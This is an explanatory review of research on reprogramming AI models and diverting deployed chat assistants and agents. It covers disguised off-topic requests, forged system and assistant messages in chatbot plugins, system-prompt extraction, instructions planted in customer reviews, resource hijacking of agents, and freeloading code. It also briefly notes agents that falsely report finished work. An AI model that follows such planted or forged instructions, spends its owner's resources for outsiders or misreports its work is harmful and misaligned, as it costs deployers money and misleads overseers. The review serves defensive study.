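Englert and Lazić approached the question from the other end, by proving that some random networks *can* be reprogrammed. Their network has *d* input values and *k* first-layer units, and computes

N(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_k max(0, w_k·x)

The entries of each *w* are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. Each *a* is randomly chosen to be 1/√k or −1/√k. The network's answer is the sign of N(x).

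The new task is a simplified version of telling two black-and-white digits apart. Its examples come from a fixed pattern φ with *d* entries, each 1/√d or −1/√d. To make an example, one picks a label *y* of 1 or −1, multiplies φ by *y* and a size ρ, then flips the sign of each entry with probability 1/2 − τ. When τ is small, the flips nearly erase the pattern, which makes the task hard.

The theorem describes what happens as the input gets larger. It assumes that:

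- k is at most d and grows like d^κ;
- ρ grows no faster than d^r;
- 1/τ grows without limit, but no faster than d^t;
- κ, r and t lie between 0 and 1, with r < 1 − κ/2 and t < κ/2.

If *d* is large enough, some program then has an expected accuracy as close to 100% as desired. With κ = 1/2, for example, r must be below 3/4 and t below 1/4. A wider network can thus handle noisier tasks, but the examples must be smaller.

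The proof constructs the program directly from the network's weights and the pattern φ, so a customer with black-box access could not construct it. The proof also does not show that ordinary training would find such a program.

### Untrained image networks, tried again

Englert and Lazić also revisited the poor results from 2018. The networks they tested contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through, using a mean and variance recorded during training. In an untrained network these default to 0 and 1, so the layers do nothing. They sent 50 images of random noise through each network so that the layers recorded sensible values, then froze the whole network.

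They also tried enlarging the digit to full size and blending it with the program, giving the digit a weight of about 4.6%, instead of putting it in a frame. Averaged over five sets of random weights, accuracy was 91.8% for EfficientNet-B0, 90.2% for Inception V3 and 90.9% for ResNet V2 101. Inception V3 had scored 45% in 2018, and ResNet V2 101 had scored 18%. ResNet V2 152 was the weakest of the six networks, at 72.0%, but had previously done no better than guessing.

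These results support the 2018 suspicion about scaling, although some of the improvement came from blending, which generally worked better than the frame. They also weaken the evidence from Zheng and colleagues, whose untrained EfficientNet got only 11.8% on the same digits. Much of the apparent benefit of training may come from well-scaled numbers inside the network. Englert and Lazić found broadly similar results on pictures of clothing and Japanese characters, with lower accuracy in several cases, but did not test harder tasks such as classifying photos.

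### When training makes reprogramming fail

Training can also make a network less flexible. Englert and Lazić prove this for two-layer networks trained on two classes that are very easy to separate. Any two examples from the same class must have a positive dot product, and any two from different classes a dot product of zero or less. Before training, the absolute value of each unit's outgoing weight must equal the norm of its incoming weights. Each class must also start with at least one unit that responds to one of its examples and pushes towards the right answer. They also assume that training continues indefinitely in infinitely small steps.

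Under these conditions, every unit's incoming weights end up pointing in one of only two directions, v₊ or v₋, unless the unit fades to nothing in comparison with the others. However many units it started with, the network then behaves much like one with two units. For any program, the accuracy on the new task is at most

1/2 + 1/2 × exp(−2dτ²c²)

where *c* is the cosine of the angle between φ and v₊ − v₋. This holds when *c* is negative, or positive if the attacker has swapped the meanings of the two labels. With *d* = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and *c* = −0.5, no program can exceed 50.3%, which is practically guessing.

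This result is narrower than it may seem. For a randomly chosen pattern, *c* is typically about 1/√d in size, and the limit in the same example rises to 99%. The theorem also assumes that the attacker fixes the meaning of the labels in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who swaps them after a failure.

In both accounts, a network's suitability depends on more than the similarity between the old and new tasks, large inputs help, and training on simple data can do harm. The failure of the Chinese-digit networks fits the second theorem only loosely, because those networks had several layers, ten classes and only ten rounds of training. Englert and Lazić left open whether long training causes such failures in realistic networks. The accounts differ mainly on untrained networks, where the newer experiments are more convincing because they removed a known defect.

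*Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) instead uses a table of how similarly a network treats each pair of inputs. It relates performance on the new task to the smallest eigenvalue of this table for the original task. An eigenvalue near zero means the network hardly distinguishes some combinations of inputs. The argument depends on additional assumptions about the original model, so it is hard to apply to a commercial service.

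### Which labels can the attacker reach?

For services that return a single label, *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* divides the unavoidable error into two parts. The first comes from information lost when the model gives the same label to pictures that the new task needs to distinguish. For example, if the model labels every digit "jigsaw puzzle", no label mapping can recover which digit was shown. The second comes from information lost when the attacker's mapping is too restricted to use the returned labels.

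An experiment in the same paper shows both problems. It used two networks that read upright digits to classify digits turned by 90 degrees as odd or even. With no change to the picture, the error was 40% for one network and 35% for the other, even with the best mapping. When the attacker could rotate the picture but had to use a mapping that split the digits into low and high, the error was still 36% and 34%. With both rotation and a free choice of mapping, the error fell to 1.0% and 0.6%, and 50 labelled examples were enough.

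The same wrapper failed on untrained networks, with errors of 44% and 51%. This does not contradict Englert and Lazić, because a rotation works only by turning the input into a digit the network can already classify, whereas their programs have thousands of adjustable values and can change much more of what the network computes.

### Black-box programs on CLIP

All these theories concern whether a good program exists or how many labelled examples are needed to choose one. A paying customer also has to find that program without gradients. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the existing methods on ten collections of photos, using CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written category names. They used 16 training photos per category and ran CLIP on their own equipment.

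| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Queries for all ten tasks, including testing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking CLIP directly | 57.2 | 0.12 million |
| One-frame black-box method | 61.4 | 613 million |
| BlackVIP | 62.9 | 754 million |
| White-box frame | 74.4 | 17 million |

At a tenth of a cent per query, the BlackVIP runs would have cost about $750,000. BlackVIP's gains were also uneven. It raised accuracy from 47.9% to 73.3% on satellite photos and from 17.9% to 44.4% on house numbers. On the other eight collections it gained only 0.6 points on average, and the one-frame method lost about half a point.

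CLIP had done poorly on the satellite photos and house numbers, so it had a lot of room to improve. On pictures of food, where it was already right 85.9% of the time, even a white-box frame lowered accuracy to 81.6%. But a low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain. On traffic signs, CLIP began at 21.0% and neither black-box method exceeded 21.5%, although a white-box frame reached 65.1%.

The gap was even wider for an ordinary classifier with 1,000 fixed labels. With the full training sets, a white-box frame averaged 56.8%, the one-frame black-box method 20.4% and BlackVIP at most 34.8%. Tsai and colleagues had found a gap of no more than three points in their laboratory tests, but that result evidently does not hold for every network and task.

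### Why GPT-4o barely responded

Zhang and colleagues then tried the satellite photos on GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI chat model that accepts images. Simply asking it to classify the photos gave 59.4% accuracy. BlackVIP reached 60.1% but raised the total cost from $14.60 to $101. The one-frame method got 59.1%. With 8,100 test photos, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o's robustness, which is plausible. In one example, the model's reply mentioned the pattern added to a picture of a flower but still correctly described the flower. The way the researchers obtained scores may also have contributed. They asked the model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 for every category. If a model writes rounded numbers, a slight change to the picture will often leave them unchanged, and the estimated slope will then be zero.

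The results on LLaVA, an open model that also chats about images, support the same conclusion. Asking the model directly scored 40.1%, and the black-box methods scored 34.1% and 39.4%, but a white-box frame reached 91.3%. A much better program therefore existed, and the black-box searches did not find it even with one million to ten million queries. Nobody can run the same check on GPT-4o without its weights.

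The search on GPT-4o was much shorter, with about 48,000 training queries for BlackVIP, judging from the reported costs. A longer search might have worked, but the small number of queries can't fully explain the failure, because the same number was enough to reach 72.1% on Clarifai's image model.

### Copying the answers to a local model

Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids the search by training a local network to imitate the service, as in their Clarifai test. The user adds one new layer to a free image network, trains only that layer to reproduce the service's scores, and then trains a frame for this network with exact gradients.

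This method reached 87.2% accuracy on GPT-4o for $0.30. But the program runs on the local network, and GPT-4o is not used after it supplies 160 answers, so the result is not evidence that an attacker can reprogram GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish their first step from ordinary copying because it only prepares the local network and works even when the service's labels differ from those of the new task. This distinction is technically fair, and the local network does end up performing a different task, but it still learns from the service by imitating the service's answers.

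The service also contributes less than it may seem to. The local network alone reached 80.1% with a frame and a new final layer, so GPT-4o's answers added about seven points and CLIP's added 5.6. When CLIP returned only its top label without a score, the method reached 70.7%, about the same as a local frame without any service.

The method does worst where a service would be most valuable, so someone who wants abilities that free models lack still has to keep querying the service. When Zhang and colleagues tried to transfer knowledge from a model specialised in skin diseases to a general image network, the local copy reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for querying the specialised model directly and 63.2% for BlackVIP. On food photos, the local copy reached only 68.8%, far below CLIP's own 85.9%. The method also needs enough examples. With four satellite photos per category, the local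 copy scored 66.1%, behind BlackVIP's 69.3%, but with 32 it reached 91.6% and BlackVIP 72.9%.

### Tests on newer models

Published tests of computed programs on commercial chat models appear to stop at GPT-4o, released in 2024. The nearest work on newer models uses edits that a person can understand, such as dividing an image into three overlapping pieces. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) searches automatically for edits that help a model with simple visual puzzles. The table shows percent accuracy without and with the edits.

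| Puzzle | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line intersections | 73.0 → 90.5 | 8.2 → 57.1 | 66.3 → 87.8 |
| Circled letter | 78.8 → 83.7 | 61.1 → 85.4 | 76.1 → 80.5 |
| Subway map | 60.0 → 62.8 | 49.6 → 61.0 | 59.7 → 60.6 |
| Overlapping shapes | 50.4 → 52.4 | 36.4 → 46.2 | 65.1 → 72.0 |

These edits improved GPT-4o's answers on every puzzle, so changing an image can still help the model when the change makes the relevant details easier to see. The edits help the models answer questions they already accept, so this isn't adversarial reprogramming, and it doesn't show whether a computed pattern could redirect any of the three models. The edits also rarely transferred between models. Dividing the image into overlapping pieces helped Claude more than another edit did, but the other edit helped GPT-4o more.

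## How are chat assistants turned to other tasks with ordinary language?

A user can give a chat assistant a new task in ordinary language, without computing an input pattern, because the underlying language model can already write programs and translate letters. Often the only barrier is a written instruction telling the model not to do such tasks.

### From writing functions to restricting them

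Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Jailbreak* that building a chatbot on a language model reverses the developer's usual job. An ordinary order-tracking program cannot write poems because nobody wrote the code for that. An order-tracking chatbot is built on a model that can already write poems, so the deployer has to stop it from doing so.

They put this in terms of probabilities. Let T be the set of tasks the product is for and C the constraints the deployer has added to the model. For an input *a* and a task *t*, P(a, t | C) is the probability that the product completes the task. The deployer wants

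- P(a, t | C) > 0 for tasks in T;
- P(a, t | C) → 0 for every task outside T, whatever the input *a*.

The second condition is the hard one to meet because it has to hold for every possible wording, and a user needs only one that gets past the constraints. These constraints are mostly sentences in the system prompt, which make some answers less likely, but the model can still give them.

Many deployers write prompts that don't limit what their application should do. Zhang, Cui and colleagues examined the public prompts of 11,176 applications on AgentBuilder, a platform run by the Chinese company Baidu, and found that 43% set no such limits.

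### How models rank instructions

When a deployer does set limits, the model has to give them priority over the user's wishes. Providers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction wins when two conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has five levels, from highest to lowest:

- **Root:** fixed rules from OpenAI that no message can override.
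- **System:** rules from OpenAI that can vary, for example with the product or the user's age.
- **Developer:** the deployer's instructions.
- **User:** the instructions of the person typing.
- **Guideline:** defaults that the context alone can override, such as not swearing, which gives way when a user asks for a realistic pirate.

Search results, files and other tool outputs have no authority of their own. The model should treat a command on a web page as information, unless it has a higher-ranking instruction to follow the command.

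The names differ between companies. OpenAI uses "developer message" for what most researchers call the system prompt, while Anthropic distinguishes between itself, the "operators" who build on its models and the end users. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps several providers' message types onto three common levels, with system or developer instructions at the top, users in the middle and tool outputs at the bottom. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same order to distinguish jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the system's safety instructions, from one kind of prompt injection, in which a tool output overrides the user.

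*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, found that a model trained on examples of conflicting instructions was much more robust than one that only had the ranking explained in its system message. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use do not yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* describes.

The hierarchy also resolves only conflicts between instructions, and a request for a Python program doesn't conflict with a system prompt as short as the one in the ACME example. OpenAI asks its models to follow the implied intent of an instruction as well as its wording, so the model has to infer whether this deployer would object. If it infers too strict a limit, it refuses reasonable questions from customers.

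### Why a limit on scope differs from a ban on harmful content

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults. Deployers and users can override only the defaults. The hard rules forbid helping someone build a bomb. This ban is the same in every product, so the provider can train the model to follow it, using many examples, before any deployer is involved.

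The limit on a chat assistant's scope exists only in its deployer's instructions. A request for a Python program is appropriate in a programming course but out of place at a bank, and nothing in the request marks it as forbidden. The model has to infer the limit from the system prompt alone and then refuse a task it has learned to do well.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) measured how well models manage this. They wrote system prompts for 21 narrow assistants, including one that only books medical appointments. Each prompt included lists of allowed and forbidden topics, a standard refusal and a warning about attempts to manipulate the model. The researchers asked 3,351 off-topic factual exam questions, first plainly and then after another language model had reworded them to look like part of the assistant's job without changing the answers. For example, the appointment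 assistant refused a fractions exercise but solved it when the question presented the fraction as part of a compliance audit.

The table gives results in English, in percent, for six commercial models and three open ones.

| Model | Accepted questions within scope | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
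| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

Most of these models refused plain off-topic questions, but many answered disguised ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on all three measures. GPT-4o mini and Mistral refused most disguised questions, but also refused more than a quarter of the questions they were supposed to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the plain off-topic questions, so a deployer who chose it for its price would have had almost no protection from ordinary misuse.

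All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The questions were short and had known answers, so the results are only a rough guide to longer tasks such as programming.

Getting a chat assistant to answer one off-topic question can make it easier to get answers to others. Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53.0% after it had answered one disguised question. The earlier answer stays in the conversation and may serve as an example of what the assistant does.

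### Plugins that let visitors forge messages

The instruction hierarchy depends on every message reaching the model with the right label. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) found in *When AI Meets the Web* that many website chatbots do not ensure this. They studied 17 plugins, which let website owners add a chatbot without programming one. Seven were for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten worked on any site.

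The researchers searched a public archive of web pages from August 2024 and found traces of these plugins on 10,417 websites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. These figures overstate the number of working chatbots. Of 200 randomly chosen sites from the first list, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, stored the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sent it back with each new question. The plugins did not check what the browser sent, so a visitor with some technical skill could rewrite the conversation, adding replies that the assistant never gave. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which the model treats as coming from the deployer. The most widely used plugin, found on about half of the affected sites, has since moved the conversation to its own servers.

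To learn what deployers tell their chatbots, the researchers tried to extract the system prompts of 300 live sites that used this plugin. Asking for the prompt directly worked on 1% of the sites, while forged assistant messages worked on 55% and forged system messages on 56%. Together, the attempts yielded 219 prompts, most of which were close copies of standard templates.

About 97% of these prompts instructed the chatbot to turn away questions outside its purpose, but the instructions are less strict than that suggests. The example Kaya and colleagues give tells the chatbot to say it is not sure when the information provided doesn't contain the answer, which doesn't clearly cover a request to write a program. They class the template behind 36% of the prompts as insecure because it sets no strict limits on unrelated tasks.

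### How often the chatbots wrote code

The researchers built a local copy of a typical chatbot rather than trying to get code from live sites. The copy was a sales assistant for a water bottle maker, and they connected it to 11 commercial models. They used three system prompts modelled on the real ones. The first had no firm limits, the second forbade tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role, and the third also explicitly forbade coding.

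The unauthorised task was to write a short, well-known Python program. Each attempt included text claiming that the chatbot's role had changed. The researchers placed this text in the user's own message, in a forged assistant message or in a forged system message, and made ten attempts for each combination.

The table gives the number of successes out of ten for the user's own message, the forged assistant message and the forged system message, in that order. The Anthropic and Google models have only two figures because they do not accept additional system messages.

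| Model | No firm limits | Unrelated tasks forbidden | Coding forbidden by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
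| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 / 10 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 9 |
| All attempts | 10% / 59% / 98% | 0% / 38% / 62% | 0% / 15% / 24% |

The 1 for GPT-4o with a forged assistant message and unrelated tasks forbidden follows from the averages that Kaya and colleagues report.

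They summarize the results as 25–100% success when the plugin fails to keep message roles separate and 0–25% when it does. Separating roles clearly reduces success, but individual results vary more than these ranges suggest. Two Claude models never wrote the program, even after forged messages, while GPT-4.1 mini followed every forged system message. A prompt that explicitly forbade coding usually helped, though attacks succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Flash with that prompt than with the general one.

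The lower range also comes largely from one model. Kaya and colleagues report that ordinary user messages succeeded about 20% of the time against the weakest prompt, but the counts come to 11 out of 110, or 10%. Ten of those successes came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other ten models together wrote the program once in 100 attempts. No user message succeeded against the two stricter prompts.

This does not mean that an ordinary visitor has almost no chance of getting code from such a chatbot, because every user message in the experiment openly tried to overrule the deployer, which training on the instruction hierarchy teaches models to resist. The researchers did not test a plain request for code, which might have worked better against the prompt without firm limits, or requests disguised as part of the chatbot's job, which got past many models in the experiments of Lei and colleagues.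 The researchers chose the best of five wordings after trials on some of the models and did not look for stronger attacks.

Plugins can also give text from third parties too much authority. Fifteen of the 17 plugins collected text from the deployer's website, including customer reviews, and seven passed it to the model as system messages. In 13 of 100 randomly chosen online shops, the chatbot repeated details from reviews, so a stranger could have planted instructions there. In the local copy with the weakest prompt, planted instructions made the chatbot search the web for a competitor's products in about 40% of runs when the plugin appended the review to the system prompt, and in 13% when it labelled the review as tool output. In this attack, the review's author sets the new task, while the user may only have asked about a water bottle.

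### Popular applications outside their own category

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested live applications with hidden prompts. They chose the 50 most popular on each of four platforms: OpenAI's GPTs store, ByteDance's Coze, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Poe, which offers models from several companies. One application disappeared before testing, leaving 199.

The researchers sorted applications into 20 categories, such as education, weather and programming, and prepared ten test tasks for each. Five came from the sample questions that applications show new users. A language model wrote the other five to fall outside the scope of particular applications, and the researchers checked them. They gave every application tasks from the other categories and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Human reviewers agreed with 283 of 300 sampled judgments.

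In the paper, a "capability upgrade" means that an application does work outside its intended scope while staying within the underlying model's safety rules. An application counted as having one if it completed tasks from at least 15 categories, and 144 of the 199 applications (72%) did. That included 49 of 50 on the GPTs store, 35 of 50 on Coze and 60 of 99 on the other two platforms combined.

The threshold of 15 categories is strict, but crossing it does not prove that anyone broke a rule. The researchers could not see the prompts, so they could not tell which developers had tried to limit their applications and which were content to offer a general assistant under a specialised name. The 72% therefore measures how many popular applications will do unrelated work, but not how many will do so against the developer's instructions.

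The paper separately reports that 178 applications (89%) completed at least one harmful task, in most cases only after the researchers had reworded it with known jailbreak techniques. Seventeen completed one without rewording. On the GPTs store, 49 of 50 applications did work from 15 or more categories, but none carried out a harmful task in its original wording. The model came with the provider's ban on harmful tasks, but it was up to each developer to limit an application's scope.

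The applications that best resisted being turned to other tasks did not let the model decide whether to perform them. One was an intelligence test that asked every visitor the same ten questions, and another produced a picture whatever the user typed. Some applications first checked whether a question was on topic, but when a language model did the checking, a suitably worded question could get past it.

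Zhang, Cui and colleagues also studied "capability downgrade", in which an input makes an application do its own job badly. Misleading text, such as a few sentences added to an unqualified applicant's CV, caused six open models to answer wrongly in 24% to 36% of 2,790 test cases. The attacker wants a wrong answer, as with adversarial examples, and does not give the model a new task.

### When the assistant controls tools and accounts

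If a chatbot only writes text, its deployer can lose little more than the price of that text. The deployer can lose more if the model can use tools, which are programs it calls to search the web, look up an order or send a message. The most popular plugin in the study by Kaya and colleagues introduced tools in February 2025, and 144 of its chatbots had them switched on that April.

The same researchers gave their water-bottle assistant a tool for notifying staff when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make it post a link of their choice to a channel the whole company could read. Ordinary user messages achieved this in 37% to 38% of attempts, whichever system prompt the assistant had. Nearly all the successes came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models. Forbidding unrelated tasks probably made no difference because sending notifications was one of the assistant's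 tasks, and the attacker changed only what it sent and where.

In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They use the term "resource hijacking" for attacks in which the attacker gets an agent to use a valuable resource for them without obtaining the resource itself. For example, an agent may refuse to reveal the key to a paid model service but still make thousands of calls to that service for the attacker.

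They divided the resources at stake into six kinds:

- computing power and storage;
- credentials and permissions;
- budgets and usage quotas;
- identities and official accounts;
- private documents and code;
- channels such as company email and approval procedures.

A language model generated 900 requests, three for each of 300 scenarios. The researchers ran them on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, in a simulated environment. The environment recorded what the agent did, because agents sometimes report finishing a job they never started. For comparison, the researchers also had the attacker ask for the resource itself, with the same goal and tools. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

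| Model | Asking for the resource | Asking the agent to use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6 | 70.0 |

The agents guarded the resources fairly well but readily used them on the attacker's behalf. Attacks worked on all six kinds of resource, with success rates between 55% and 98% depending on the model and the kind of resource. On Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 72.3% of the attacks succeeded.

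Gemini-3.5-Flash has the lowest rate, but this was not due to greater caution. Only 5% of its failed attacks ended in a refusal or another response based on safety or authorisation, compared with about half for the other three models. In 83%, the agent never used the resource and gave no clear safety reason. A more capable version might well complete more of the attacker's work.

The researchers also tried two attacks outside the simulation. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, an agent used its paid model access to run an evaluation for an outsider. In a group on Lark, a workplace chat service, another agent used its owner's graphics processors to train a model for an outsider. The researchers set up both agents themselves, so these cases show that the attack works on real platforms but not how often other people's agents are exposed to it.

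The high success rates are less surprising given how little information the agent had about who was asking. Without added defences, OpenClaw passed on the attacker's request unchanged, and the request looked like normal work. The instruction hierarchy helps little here because it ranks message types and does not identify people. In a group chat, requests from the owner and a stranger may both reach the model as user messages with the same authority. To tell them apart, the agent needs reliable information about who is asking and what that person is allowed to use, which the wording of the request cannot provide.

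## How much misuse of deployed services has been observed?

Researchers carried out nearly all the misuse described so far. They trained the frames, wrote the disguised questions and often ran the target models too. Their experiments show that such misuse is possible but don't measure how many people do it. Evidence about misuse by other people comes from one large survey of public code, a few reports by companies that sell protection against abuse, and viral posts, some probably fake, about shop and restaurant chatbots.

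### A survey of freeloading software

Service freeloading means repackaging a product's free model access as a separate programming interface (API), against the provider's terms. A freeloading program might pass requests from a coding tool to the free web version of a chat assistant and return the answers, so that the tool works as if it were using a paid API. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for such programs on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

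A project counted if its code got free access to the model behind a product meant for use through a website or app, offered its own interface to other programs, and relayed requests and answers between the two. Projects that relied only on paid subscriptions, official developer APIs or models on the user's own computer did not count.

The researchers began with 100 projects found by hand. Two of them used the first 30 to settle on rules, then judged the other 70 separately and almost always agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.919, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Of the 100 projects, 76 qualified. The researchers then ran 24 searches on GitHub and narrowed the results in steps.

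| Step | Projects left |
|---|---|
| Search results without duplicates | 5,181 |
| Remove tutorials and lists of links | 5,032 |
| Keep projects that offer a common type of language-model interface | 1,216 |
| Keep those that pass requests to a model and return its answers | 767 |
| Keep those whose access to the model is free | 510 |
| Check every remaining project by hand | 507 |

In the fourth step, OpenAI's coding agent Codex traced where each program sent its requests. The researchers also checked 100 of the excluded projects and found two that belonged in the set. Adding these two and the hand-picked projects brought the total to 513, which implies that the automated search had found all but four of the 76 hand-picked projects. This is reassuring, although the researchers had used those same 76 to design the search.

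The search probably missed some projects. If 2% of the roughly 4,500 excluded candidates belonged in the set, there would be about 90 more. The 2% comes from a sample of only 100, so the true number could be between about ten and a little over 300. The search also could not find private code, projects on other sites or projects described in unusual terms.

### What the projects connect to

The 513 projects use 64 services, half of which appear in no more than two projects each. Four chat products are far more popular. DeepSeek's web chat appears in 105 projects, Google's Gemini in 86, Alibaba's Qwen in 57 and ChatGPT in 37. In total, 264 projects (51.5%) use at least one of these four.

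Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 "inference paths", or routes through a project's code from an incoming request to a service's model and back. These are not 1,588 separate weaknesses, because one project can have several paths to the same service, for instance when it handles complete answers and word-by-word answers in different parts of its code. When the researchers merged paths with the same project, service, type of interface and method of access, 682 remained.

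The table shows the main methods. Every path uses exactly one of the first three, and the others overlap.

| What the code does | Paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| Sends requests straight to the product's servers | 1,322 | 83.2% |
| Works through a web browser | 228 | 14.4% |
| Works through the provider's own desktop or command-line program | 38 | 2.4% |
| Rebuilds the prompt or conversation history | 794 | 50.0% |
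| Controls who may use the new interface | 569 | 35.8% |
| Retries failed requests, sometimes by another route | 357 | 22.5% |
| Selects or rotates accounts | 304 | 19.1% |
| Imports and stores login credentials | 298 | 18.8% |
| Turns the model's text into commands for tools | 210 | 13.2% |

The counts for the overlapping methods are less certain than the others. Codex proposed most of the classifications, and the researchers reviewed them, removing 23 and adding 8. They reported 1,398 proposals, but their full table of 30 methods contains about 8,000 entries, far more than the proposals and the smaller hand-classified sample combined, so it is unclear what the 1,398 refers to.

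Few of these methods resemble the attacks studied in research on reprogramming and off-topic requests. Someone who reprograms a photo service or talks a support chatbot into writing code uses the ordinary interface and changes only the input. Most freeloading projects instead imitate the requests that a product's own website or app sends to its servers. They also rewrite prompts, mainly to fit another program's request into the form the product expects.

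The task is also often one that the service offers to everyone, such as when a person uses one of these projects to send ChatGPT a programming question. The provider objects to the route, the number of accounts or the resale of the answers, and nearly all the services prohibit at least one of these practices in their terms. Among the 64 services, only Chipotle's support chatbot, Pepper, clearly belongs to a restaurant or shop. The survey therefore provides much evidence of people taking free access but very little of people giving models unintended tasks.

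### Code is not traffic

Programmers created 477 of these projects (93.0%) in 2026. The monthly number rose from 41 in July to 78 in August and 91 in September, then fell to 84 in October. Hou and colleagues conclude that freeloading is growing rapidly, which is plausible, but the dates alone aren't enough to establish it. The researchers took their snapshot in November 2026, so it omits older projects that their owners had already deleted. They also don't compare the increase with GitHub's overall growth, at a time when coding agents have made it much easier to start a project of any kind.

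Some of the new projects contain old code. In 283 of them, the history includes changes made before the project appeared on GitHub, and 90 share part of their history with at least one other project. The researchers also followed 199 projects that had some activity in their first month and found that 110 had none in the next three months.

Most of the projects attract almost no attention. The median project had one GitHub star, which users give to bookmark a project or show approval, and three quarters had fewer than ten. The ten most popular projects had 89% of all the stars, including 75,841 for one that was about two months old. Stars are also a poor measure of freeloading, because the leading projects are broader tools that connect many models to many programs, and people may star or use them for other reasons.

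These findings do not measure how many requests the projects send. The researchers read code and providers' documentation, but do not report running the projects or seeing any provider's traffic. A project's popularity may not reflect its use, since one with a single star could serve thousands of customers from a private server and a famous one could go unused by most people who download it. Someone who connects a single free account to a coding tool may use no more than the account's normal allowance. The provider's loss is likely to be larger when an operator pools accounts, but code that can rotate accounts does so only if someone supplies them.

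A few reports describe misuse in practice. Hou and colleagues report that in April 2026 the maintainer of one DeepSeek project raised concerns that operators were registering accounts in bulk and using the software to relay other people's requests. They also cite Stytch, which sells login and fraud-prevention software. Stytch reported that attackers had opened thousands of accounts at Kilo Code, a maker of coding tools, to collect free credits, then resold the accounts or sent paying customers' traffic through them. Okta, another login company, described a service called Poison Claude that advertised cheap model access and pooled promotional credits from AWS.

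In *Protecting against token theft*, a May 2026 article from the web-hosting company Vercel, Ubl describes a similar trade, in which outsiders run costly requests through other companies' AI products and resell the results at a discount. Ubl mentions traffic spikes that could cost tens of thousands of dollars. These accounts describe real customers and bills, so they are better evidence of use than code on GitHub. But they come from companies that sell services to the victims and chose which cases to publish.

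Estimates of how common the abuse is also vary. Singh reported Stripe's figure of more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies, while Hou and colleagues cite a March 2026 Stripe analysis that found suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of sign-ups. Without the definitions behind both figures, it is hard to say whether abuse more than doubled, Stripe counted differently or the samples differed.

### Chipotle's Pepper: probably real, but unconfirmed

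In March 2026, posts spread online that appeared to show Pepper, Chipotle's customer-service agent, answering programming questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) traces the claim to a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the chief executive of Docket. Docket sells software for testing customer-service agents, so Hooda had a commercial reason to publicise such a failure. The article, dated March 24, adds that Chipotle had already fixed the problem, but gives no source for this.

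Chipotle spokesperson Sally Evans called the viral post "Photoshopped" and wrote that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code," according to *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, published in April. Evans did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use or why Chipotle thought the image was fake. The apparent author of the post did not reply to CIO.com's messages.

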